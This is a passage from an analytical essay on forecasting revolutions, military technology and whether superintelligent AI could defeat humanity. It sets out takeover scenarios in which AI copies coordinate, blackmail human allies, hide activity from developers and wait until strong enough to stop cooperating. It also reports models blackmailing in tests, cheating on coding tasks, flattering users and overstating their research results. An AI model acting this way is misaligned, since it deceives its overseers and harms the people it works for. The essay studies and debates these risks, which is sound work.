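The Political Instability Task Force, a group of scholars funded by the CIA, tried a third approach. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its model, based on worldwide data from 1955 to 2003. The model used four factors: a country's type of regime, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. It was more than 80 percent accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that later suffered civil war or a breakdown of democracy from those that stayed stable. Type of regime mattered most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were in the greatest danger.

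That is impressive for such a simple model, but instability is rare, so even an accurate model gives many false alarms. Suppose that 3 of 160 countries will become unstable, and that the model correctly classifies 80 percent of both the unstable and the stable countries. It will flag 2.4 of the 3 and also about 31 of the 157 that remain stable, so only about one warning in fourteen is correct. Such warnings can help an aid agency decide where to look more closely, but a government deciding whether to abandon an ally would need far more reliable ones. The model was also not designed to predict a peaceful move towards democracy like Czechoslovakia's.

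The timing of later revolutions was also hard to predict. Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian vegetable seller, set himself on fire in December 2010 after a humiliating encounter with the police, and Tunisia's president fled four weeks later. Tunisia's low infant mortality would have lowered its predicted risk of instability in the Goldstone model. On 25 January 2011 the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, called Egypt's government stable, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned seventeen days later. Kuran wrote in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their preferences.

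The uprisings fit Kuran's theory well, but perhaps too easily, because the theory also allows a cascade to stop early, as in his second society. It could have fit Bahrain, where the monarchy crushed the protests, as easily as Tunisia. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that popular accounts of a "Facebook Revolution" lost important parts of the original threshold models.

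### Kabul and Damascus

The Taliban captured their first Afghan provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul on the 15th. That week, American officials reported an intelligence estimate that the city might fall within ninety days. They were right that the Taliban were winning but badly misjudged how fast. Afghan soldiers and governors had been surrendering one after another, often by negotiation, and each surrender made it more dangerous for the others to keep resisting.

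The Afghan government's collapse in August 2021 was a cascade, but not necessarily one of hidden preferences, since many of those who gave up presumably disliked the Taliban. Kuran contrasts his theory with an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join the winning side as soon as it benefits them, whatever they privately believe. The Afghan collapse looks more like Tullock's theory. An analyst with a perfect secret poll of Afghan opinion might therefore have made a worse forecast than one who had asked soldiers whether they expected their neighbours to fight.

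Syria's government fell almost as fast. Rebels launched an offensive towards Aleppo on 27 November 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December, after his army had largely stopped fighting. The Arab League had readmitted Syria the year before, on the assumption that he had won the civil war. Collins's way of thinking is more useful here, because Assad depended on outside powers that had overextended themselves. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. The Afghan government had similarly depended on American aircraft and contractors. An analyst could have called both governments fragile for these reasons, but could not have predicted the month they would fall.

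Neither case is a clean test, because Kuran excluded regimes that fall in long civil wars and Collins's principles concern empires rather than their client states.

### Measuring thresholds

One way to deal with invisible thresholds is to measure them. *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior* describes a method that pays people according to their answers, and uses it to measure more than 5,000 American adults' thresholds for supporting affirmative action. Thresholds varied widely from person to person, and they shifted when federal policy on affirmative action changed, even though people's beliefs about the policy and its benefits did not. Measurements can therefore go out of date in a crisis, just when they are of interest. In a dictatorship, it would also be hard to persuade people that answering was safe.

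Newer forecasting systems use more data and update more often than the Goldstone model. ViEWS, run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Recent violence is the best predictor of further violence, so these systems do best where a war is already under way. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting the outbreak of conflict in a previously peaceful country the field's hard problem. They have made some progress on it by tracking shifts in the topics of newspaper reports, though these reports are less informative where the press is censored.

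## How accurate military technology forecasts have been

Forecasters seem to have done better with military technology than with revolutions. The strongest evidence comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they checked predictions American writers made in the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 and found about three-quarters of them correct.

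### The 1990s forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions from five sources: a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army planning project, a news magazine article and Ralph Peters's adventure novel *The War in 2020*. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air systems, and anything too vague to judge. Ten senior Army scientists graded the predictions independently, each judging only those in fields they knew. A prediction counted as true if, by 2020, a system of that kind had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered use, even experimentally, in any country. Graders could give partial credit but seldom did.

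The 81 predictions had an average score of 0.76. Sixty-six of them (81 percent) earned at least half credit, and 72 (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising. In a summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

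Predictions about information did much better than predictions about physical things. The 38 about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Even on the less favourable of two tests, chance would produce such a gap only about 3.5 percent of the time. Weapons fired at targets in plain view scored worst, at 0.50, partly because the sources contradicted each other. Some predicted laser weapons on aircraft, while another predicted none on aircraft or ground vehicles, and they split similarly over electromagnetic guns, so at most seven of the nine predictions in that category could have been right.

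Some predictions were easy, such as that "computers will be widely used on the battlefield", or that there would be a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force already had. As Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* points out, anyone can score well by making only easy forecasts, and studies like this one rarely show how a simple baseline method would have done on the same questions. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' qualifications, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which exaggerated both the sources' errors and their successes.

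A smaller study that they cite does allow comparison with a crude baseline. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin for each would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, but an informed guess might also have beaten the coin.

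### Older forecasts and a stricter rule

In 1967 the futurist and nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, which is poor for events considered very likely. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications were correct. In each of the other eight fields, which included defence, aerospace and biotechnology, at most 50 percent were correct. Albright argues that forecasters did better on computing because its power was already rising and its cost falling steadily in 1967, which gave them a trend to extend.

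*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and expert judgment was best at predicting whether it would. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early. The success rate was 38 to 39 percent for horizons of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones.

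Much of the difference between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so the event would have to happen between about 2013 and 2027. If the forecast was about a weapon that entered service in 2005, it would fail this test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which didn't penalize forecasts when the event happened early.

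The stricter rule can produce odd verdicts. A follow-up that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the same research team marked a 1975 forecast of deep-space antennas for 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the antennas had been in place since 1972. But it is useful to count early arrivals as errors, because someone who needs a defence ready before a weapon appears is in more danger from a weapon that comes fifteen years early than from one that comes late.

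### Trends that continue through new inventions

In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, Kott (2019) argues that forecasters can also predict how powerful future weapons will be without knowing what those weapons are. He compared direct-fire weapons from 1300 to 2015, from bowmen to tanks, by the kinetic energy each could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and every 15 years after that, so it doubled twelve times between then and 2015, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. In Kott's account, each technology eventually levels off and a disruptive invention overtakes it, which keeps the long-term trend steady.

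This is a good but incomplete answer to Popper, because a forecaster can count on somebody inventing something without saying what. The trend can still break, as it did in the 1830s. Someone who extended the old trend for 60 years from that point would have expected the measure to double, but it rose about sixteenfold. The measure can also stop being the one that matters. A small drone with an explosive charge scores badly on kinetic energy per second, yet drones of this kind did much of the killing in Ukraine.

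### Hit rate and coverage

All these scores are based only on the items that forecasters listed, so they can measure the hit rate (the share of forecasts that came true) but not coverage (the share of important developments that anyone had forecast).

Suppose a panel makes 100 forecasts and 76 come true. Historians later agree that 20 developments mattered, and only 8 of them were on the panel's list. The hit rate is 76 percent, but the coverage is 8/20, or 40 percent. An army that prepared for everything on the list would still have been unprepared for 12 of the 20 important developments. The other 68 correct forecasts would have concerned things that made little difference.

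A panel can raise its hit rate without raising its coverage, and the reverse. If it adds 100 near-certainties and all come true, its hit rate rises to 176/200, or 88 percent, while coverage stays at 40 percent. If it instead adds 100 wild guesses and only four come true, all among the twelve it had missed, coverage rises to 12/20, or 60 percent, but the hit rate falls to 80/200, or 40 percent. A panel that wants to look accurate therefore has a reason to leave out forecasts that would improve its coverage.

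Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the technologies their sources failed to predict. They call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulty of grading the predictions, because they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as wrongly predicting one.

### Attempts to count the misses

No study appears to have taken an independent list of the developments that turned out to matter and checked how many of them military forecasts had covered. The closest is a review of STAR21, a set of technology forecasts that the National Research Council produced for the US Army in 1992. *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008) asked senior Army scientists what STAR21 had got right, got wrong and missed altogether. They gave it a C. STAR21 was about right on about a quarter of the topics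 they identified and had missed just under a quarter, including the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communications, handheld GPS receivers, small drones and robots for handling roadside bombs.

The review lists 34 developments that STAR21 either got about right or underestimated and 22 that it missed, so its coverage was roughly 34/56, or 61 percent. Among the developments that Lyons and colleagues considered most important to the Army, coverage was 14/26, or about 54 percent. The hit rate was lower, at about 35 percent, since only 28 of the roughly 80 things STAR21 forecast turned out about right.

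These percentages are rough, because each scientist named the misses that came to mind in their own field, and the rise of the internet counts the same as an omission in chemical modelling. Other STAR21 volumes did mention GPS and very small drones. The grades also depend on when the forecasts were reviewed. In 2008 the reviewers listed neural networks among STAR21's wrong forecasts because they had not taken hold in the Army. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so a new panel might well call the same forecast right but early.

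Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, made a similar count for civilian technology. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named 40 breakthrough technologies in four annual lists between 2001 and 2005, and 33 were specific enough to check. Only four of those 33 had annual sales above $10 billion about a decade later. Funk found eight other technologies above $10 billion that the magazine had never named, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. By his definitions, coverage was at most 4/12, because he did not try to find every technology the magazine missed. The magazine could arguably get some credit for cloud computing, since it had named the closely related grid computing, but its only smartphone-related entry in those years was on cell-phone viruses.

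### Drones in Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after Kott and Perconti had published their grades, so the war tests the same predictions again. Several look very accurate. Three of the five sources expected swarms of armed drones to destroy ground targets. The magazine article predicted that front-line troops would have palm-sized drones that would send back pictures from several hundred yards ahead. The Army project expected a soldier to carry a miniature precision weapon that could destroy a tank, which fairly describes a small quadcopter with an explosive charge.

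The predictions did not include how cheap drones would be. Roman Kostenko, who chairs the defence and intelligence committee of Ukraine's parliament, said in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of Russian and Ukrainian casualties. Many were small aircraft that cost less than $1,000 each and that a pilot steered into the target by live video. Ukrainian officials said the country had made more than a million of them in 2024. Mass production for smartphones and other consumer goods had made the cameras, chips and batteries cheap, so an analyst who did not foresee the smartphone was also unlikely to foresee the cheap drone.

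The forecasts also missed countermeasures against drones. The 1990s sources predicted that drones would carry jammers and that powerful jammers would destroy enemy electronics, but none of the 81 predictions mentions soldiers jamming the drones themselves. In Ukraine, both sides jammed drones' radio links, and both then began to fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre instead. They also hung nets over supply roads to stop drones. The list omits fibre and nets too, though both were foreseeable by MacIntyre's test, since armies had guided missiles by wire for decades. Kott and Perconti's grading rule could not account for such omissions. It gave full credit for a drone swarm that had passed its tests, even if no army had found a use for it. Biddle would add that an army's methods matter more than its devices.

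Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, came closer in a 2020 blog post about what a 20-year lead in military technology might look like. He listed technologies likely to matter in a conventional war around 2040, and argued that an AI system that was good but "not godlike" at engineering could deliver them much sooner. He claimed no expertise, and guessed that if he became an expert he would delete about a third of the list and add a similar number of new items. That amounts to expecting about two-thirds of the list to be right, and the list to include about two-thirds of the technologies that belonged on it.

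Kokotajlo expected drones that crash into their targets to be cheap enough to use in swarms. His estimate of $10,000 each, which he called conservative, was more than ten times the price of the drones Ukraine later used. He expected crews to launch them from ordinary civilian trucks, and in June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. In his example of a countermeasure, one side uses nets and the other prints net-cutters overnight to defeat them.

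He also made mistakes. He left out jamming, though he later said he had considered including it. He expected large autonomous swarms, but in the first years of the war human pilots flew most of the drones one at a time. He expected small drone submarines to blockade coasts, but Ukraine used uncrewed speedboats loaded with explosives to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet into hiding. He also predicted rockets that land troops anywhere within minutes and balloons that carry bombs by the million. Neither had played a part in the war by 2025, though his date for them is still well ahead.

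Cheap attack drones came to dominate the fighting around 2025. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a 20-year forecast made in 2020 has to come true between 2034 and 2046, so Kokotajlo's best prediction would count as a failure. The war has not tested his larger claim, that a 20-year lead might be enough for a small group to take over the world, because neither side had such a lead and each quickly copied the other's drones.

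Kokotajlo also had an advantage over the writers of the 1990s, because cheap quadcopters were already on sale when he wrote and Islamic State had dropped grenades from them in Iraq several years earlier. His success with drones is good evidence for extrapolating from current capabilities, but it is weak evidence about anyone's ability to foresee a weapon whose parts do not yet exist.

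## The argument that superintelligent AI would win by unknown means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grant that nobody can describe such a weapon in advance, much as Popper held that nobody can predict future knowledge. But they think the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is still predictable. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they forecast that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, every human being will die.

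### Easy calls and hard calls

The book's introduction distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones, using two opening examples that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. If you buy a lottery ticket, you will almost certainly lose, though nobody can predict how you will choose your numbers or which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later. In both cases, nearly all the possibilities lead to the same result. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible draws, and a ticket wins the jackpot in only one of them.

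Chess is the third example. You can predict that Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human, will beat you, even though you can't predict its moves. If you could, you would play as well as it does. Under the chess rating system, a player rated d points above their opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, and calculating these scores doesn't require knowing what moves either side will make.

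These examples support the argument less than they seem to. We can predict what will happen with the lottery and the ice cube because we understand the full range of possibilities, but nobody can list the possible futures with a superintelligence and count those in which people survive. The chess formula summarises a huge number of recorded games in which both sides began with equal pieces, and no engine can win with only its king left. Humanity would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies, so the comparison with chess holds only if superior skill can overcome that advantage, or if people hand much of it over.

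Easy calls also fail sometimes. The book mentions Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her aircraft broke up at about 10,000 metres in 1972. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". By the book's standard this was a hard call, because it named a technology and a date. The distinction is fair, but a forecast that names neither is also much harder to prove wrong.

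### Winning and wanting to win

The argument needs at least six premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. The machine could affect the physical world, through money, computer networks, robots or human helpers.
3. There are ways to defeat humanity that it could find and use before people stopped it.
4. No other AI of similar ability would stop it.
5. Present training methods would give it aims that conflict with human survival.
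6. Its developers would not discover and correct those aims in time.

The first four support the claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. The last two support the claim that it would want to start one, or would destroy people as a side effect of wanting something else. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" loosely, in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish wants to win, so neither claim requires the machine to be conscious.

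Lawfare reports that they support the first premise by arguing that companies could build AI that automates AI research, and that no law of physics prevents silicon minds from matching biological ones. For the third, they expect "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", and compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. But in 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital despite his guns. He took it the following year with tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. The conquest shows that a small force can bring down a large state, but alliances and disease probably contributed more to the Aztecs' defeat than unfamiliar weapons did.

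The authors also say that their case does not depend on a wonder weapon. Their online supplement to the book, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, discusses machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, and could perhaps release a fatal toxin everywhere at once. But they write that this guess "isn't critical" to their case, and they left such machines out of the story that fills the middle of the book. *Book Review*, a long and mostly favourable summary, picks out three hard steps in that story, none of which is an invention: many copies of one AI work together towards a shared goal, they gain a large lead over every other AI, and people fail to mount a coordinated response.

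Yudkowsky and Soares argue on different grounds that a superintelligent AI would want to win. They say that training a system to succeed at tasks also trains it to persist and get round obstacles. They add that training shapes a system's aims only indirectly, as evolution shaped human tastes. Ice cream did not exist when humans were evolving, and an observer of early humans could not easily have predicted that their descendants would love it. They also argue that, for most of the aims an AI might end up with, keeping humans alive would not be the best use of the available matter and energy.

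Chess does not support this part of the argument. In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained that he could predict the result of Garry Kasparov's games because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve. But the book holds that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict". Its conclusion therefore depends on nearly every possible set of aims being fatal to us, which past chess games cannot establish.

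Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to. He thinks the ability alone is reason enough not to build one, whether the chance that it would turn on us is 10, 50 or 90 percent. That seems right about the danger, but a government weighing a ban against AI's benefits would still care a great deal which figure was correct.

An AI might also win without killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that people live in widely separated places and very different conditions, so some might survive even a worldwide disaster. They think anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI would go on to use up the planet, but this is plausible only if the AI's aims have no natural stopping point.

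### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes the argument without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but nothing more, and that are dangerous because there are so many of them. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, its developer already owns enough computers to run a vast number of copies.

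If training an AI takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year (10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds)). Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. But if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be only about three million at the start.

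Karnofsky assumes, without explaining why, that these systems would turn on people. He also assumes they would be willing to cooperate with one another, and asks what would follow. The AIs might recruit or blackmail human allies, rent property through those allies, and hide their activities from the companies running the AIs. They could then build up a base that governments were unable or unwilling to attack. His scenario includes research into new weapons, such as biological ones, but it needs no technology stranger than what a large, well-funded team of human experts might produce.

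One objection is that different companies and governments would have their own AI systems, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power is no protection if the AI systems side with each other against humans. Another objection is that there would be warning signs. He answers that rebels often wait quietly until they see a chance of winning together.

This resembles Kuran's account of revolutions, in which each person's decision to join depends on how many others already have. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than citizens of a dictatorship, because each could guess from its own inclinations what the others would do. But because the copies are alike, the developer could also learn about all of them by catching one. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends less on undiscovered technology than Yudkowsky and Soares's does, and more on AIs being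 able to coordinate.

### Bostrom's urn and Nielsen's recipe for ruin

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. This argument does not depend on the aims of AI systems. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. In fact a bomb needs uranium or plutonium of a kind that is very hard to produce, but physicists could not have known that before they understood fission.

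Even if each invention has only a 0.1 percent chance of being a black ball, the chance of at least one black ball in 1,000 inventions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The result depends on the odds staying the same, and there is little reason to think they would. If each invention also leaves civilisation slightly better protected, so that the odds fall by 1 percent of their value with each draw, the total risk never rises above about 10 percent, however many draws people make. If the odds instead grow by 0.1 percent of their value with each draw, because new tools put more power into fewer hands, the risk over 1,000 draws is about 82 percent.

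Nobody knows the starting odds either, and having survived so far is some evidence that they are low. Suppose someone considers odds of one in a thousand and one in a million per draw equally likely, then survives 1,000 draws. The probability that the higher odds are correct falls from 50 to about 27 percent, and the estimated risk over the next 1,000 draws falls from 32 to 17 percent. Some philosophers distrust this reassurance because only survivors can do the calculation.

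Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing dangerous acts and governing itself globally. He did not offer the urn as a way of calculating risk.

In a 2025 talk, the physicist Michael Nielsen asked whether nature contains a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. A superintelligence might quickly find recipes that humans would have taken centuries to discover, if they discovered them at all. The danger would exist even if the superintelligence had no goals of its own, because some person would want to use the recipe. Nielsen's example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and hoped to bring about the apocalypse. He concluded that research on making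 AI obey its developers may add to the danger, since it makes powerful AI easier to sell without making the world less vulnerable.

Developers could train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen thought somebody would always build a version without the restrictions. He may be too pessimistic about people's ability to foresee which inventions will be dangerous. One of his own examples is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Scientists who had been working towards them published a warning in 2024 and gave up the work, well before anyone could make one. But such foresight takes time. If AI compressed a century of inventions into a decade, people would have a tenth as long to examine each one, and that alone would probably make each invention more likely to lead to catastrophe.

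### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports its central claim with parables instead of experiments. They argue that no observation can count against a theory that concerns only future superintelligences and predicts nothing about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and later said the evidence had fit their theory all along. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, so they have a stake in the dispute.

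Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence in an online appendix. They list AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users or reinforced their delusions, and they say systems with alien drives would be expected to behave this way. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a superintelligence with a human appetite for power would be dangerous too.

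They also attack the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which don't record what a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who usually absorbs the values of the surrounding culture. This argument weakens the ice cream example considerably, but it does not show that training instils the right values, or that those values would hold in situations nobody trained for.

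Both objections concern whether an AI would want to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues say much less against the claim that a superintelligence could do so, and their main argument there is about how AI would become that powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares see a sharp line between a "before", when AI is too weak to resist correction, and an "after", when it must already be safe because nobody would get a second try. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can find and fix problems.

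Part of the reply to them is that a theory may concern an event nobody can safely stage. The decisive test of Brodie's claim about retaliation, for example, would have been a nuclear war. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had also described how AI systems might behave better and better as they grew more capable, until one was strong enough to stop cooperating. If so, years of good behaviour from weaker systems would prove little about stronger ones. Kuran's society of ten people shows how this is possible in principle, because its members' private views can shift slowly while their public behaviour stays the same until it changes all at once.

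The drawback of this defence is that anyone who counts the blackmail as evidence for the theory must also count its absence as evidence against it. Suppose you think AI systems have a 60 percent chance of misbehaving in tests if they have dangerous drives and a 30 percent chance if they do not. Seeing misbehaviour should double your odds that the drives exist, and seeing none should multiply them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Yudkowsky himself has long taught this rule as "conservation of expected evidence". Barnett and colleagues seem to be right on this point, and the ordinary good behaviour of most AI systems should count at least somewhat against the theory.

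They conclude that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. The history of bombing supports both sides. Planners in 1938 would have done far better to rely on the full record from Barcelona than on theories of air power, yet they could not have predicted Hiroshima from any record of earlier raids. Forecasts based on precedent are usually right, but they are most likely to miss inventions that change the scale of what is possible.

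### What language models changed

Some arguments from before 2020 have had to change. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the scenario that Yudkowsky and others used to defend, in which a small team with very little computing power builds an unimpressive system that makes itself superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Large companies have since built the leading models with enormous numbers of chips and released a long series of intermediate versions. Yudkowsky and Soares now propose that treaty inspectors monitor anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. This plan makes sense only if AI development needs a lot of hardware, although such a low limit suggests that they still worry about small projects.

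Writers also used to illustrate the danger with a machine that caused a disaster by following an instruction literally, because nobody could write down everything people value. Language models usually understand requests and generally do what the person intended. Defenders of the older view reply that the hard part was always making a machine care about what people want, not understand it. This position is coherent, and Bostrom's 2014 scenario shows that someone held a similar view before language models could understand requests this well. But if it is right, the examples of literal-minded machines explain less of the danger.

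The claim that intelligence does not guarantee good aims has held up, mainly because it is a claim about what is possible. The idea that systems trained to succeed will work around obstacles has held up too. In a security test described in *Book Review*, OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a server that turned out not to be running. The model found a way to start the server so that it would output the text directly. This shows that a model can persist at a task it was given, which is weaker evidence than showing that it wants power beyond that task.

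Yudkowsky also made a successful forecast about capability. In 2006 he expected that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain proteins fold, which many people thought absurd. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of a great many proteins without being generally superintelligent. Yudkowsky was right that machines could solve the problem, but he overestimated how much intelligence it would take.

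### AI as an inventor in 2026

The claim that a superintelligence would win through new inventions was almost pure speculation when MIRI's researchers first made it. There is now evidence about machine invention, and the strongest comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

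How fast progress looks depends on which problems one counts. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used five older lists of famous problems and found that AI had helped solve three of the problems that year. Lists can also mislead by showing solved problems as open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the website tracking the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier without anyone noticing. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them avoids most such errors, because specialists would usually know if a much-discussed problem had a solution.

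When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, it said each solution cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. That number matters more for judging the model's success rate than for judging its ability to invent. Even if the model had failed on 490 other problems at the same cost per problem, all 500 attempts would have cost about $1 million.

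According to Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two already available models also proved one of the ten results once people thought to ask them. Nobody had measured this ability, so an extrapolation from measured capabilities would have missed it.

Cryptographic discoveries are closer to weapons. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the attack effectively halved the strength of the key. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit system would cut the work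 from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage, but an AI system or a government that had made it secretly after deployment would have had an advantage its rivals did not know about.

Epoch AI found much weaker results on a different kind of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to devise an AI training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew of it, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

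This test covered only one method, and newer models have since surpassed those tested. Even so, inventing a training method resembles engineering more than proving theorems does. A model working on mathematics can try thousands of arguments and use a proof-checking program to reject the bad ones. To invent a training method, a model has to choose which experiments are worth running, interpret noisy results, and recognize when its own conclusions are unfounded. This kind of invention also matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect AI that improves AI to be the most likely path to superintelligence.

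### Technology that needs experiments

Physical inventions need slower and more expensive experiments than these. The book's supplement page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* admits that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. If an invention would take humans 40 years of thinking and ten years of waiting for experiments, even instantaneous thought would leave the ten years of waiting. Shortening that wait would require improving the experiments.

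Proponents of this argument expect a superintelligence to shorten the wait for experimental results. It could reinterpret old data, run many quick tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Suppose a 50-year project includes ten years of waiting for results, and a superintelligence could do the rest of the work almost instantly. If it also cut the waiting time by three quarters, the project would take about two and a half years.

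The examples given for this argument are less persuasive than the general point. One is the Human Genome Project, in which scientists kept improving their methods and mapped most of the genome in the final two years. But the project finished only two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Another is Einstein's theory of gravity, which physicists could accept before the eclipse of 1919 because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein could draw on many decades of precise measurements of the planets. Nobody has comparable data on self-copying machines, which do not exist, and a superintelligence might have to collect it.

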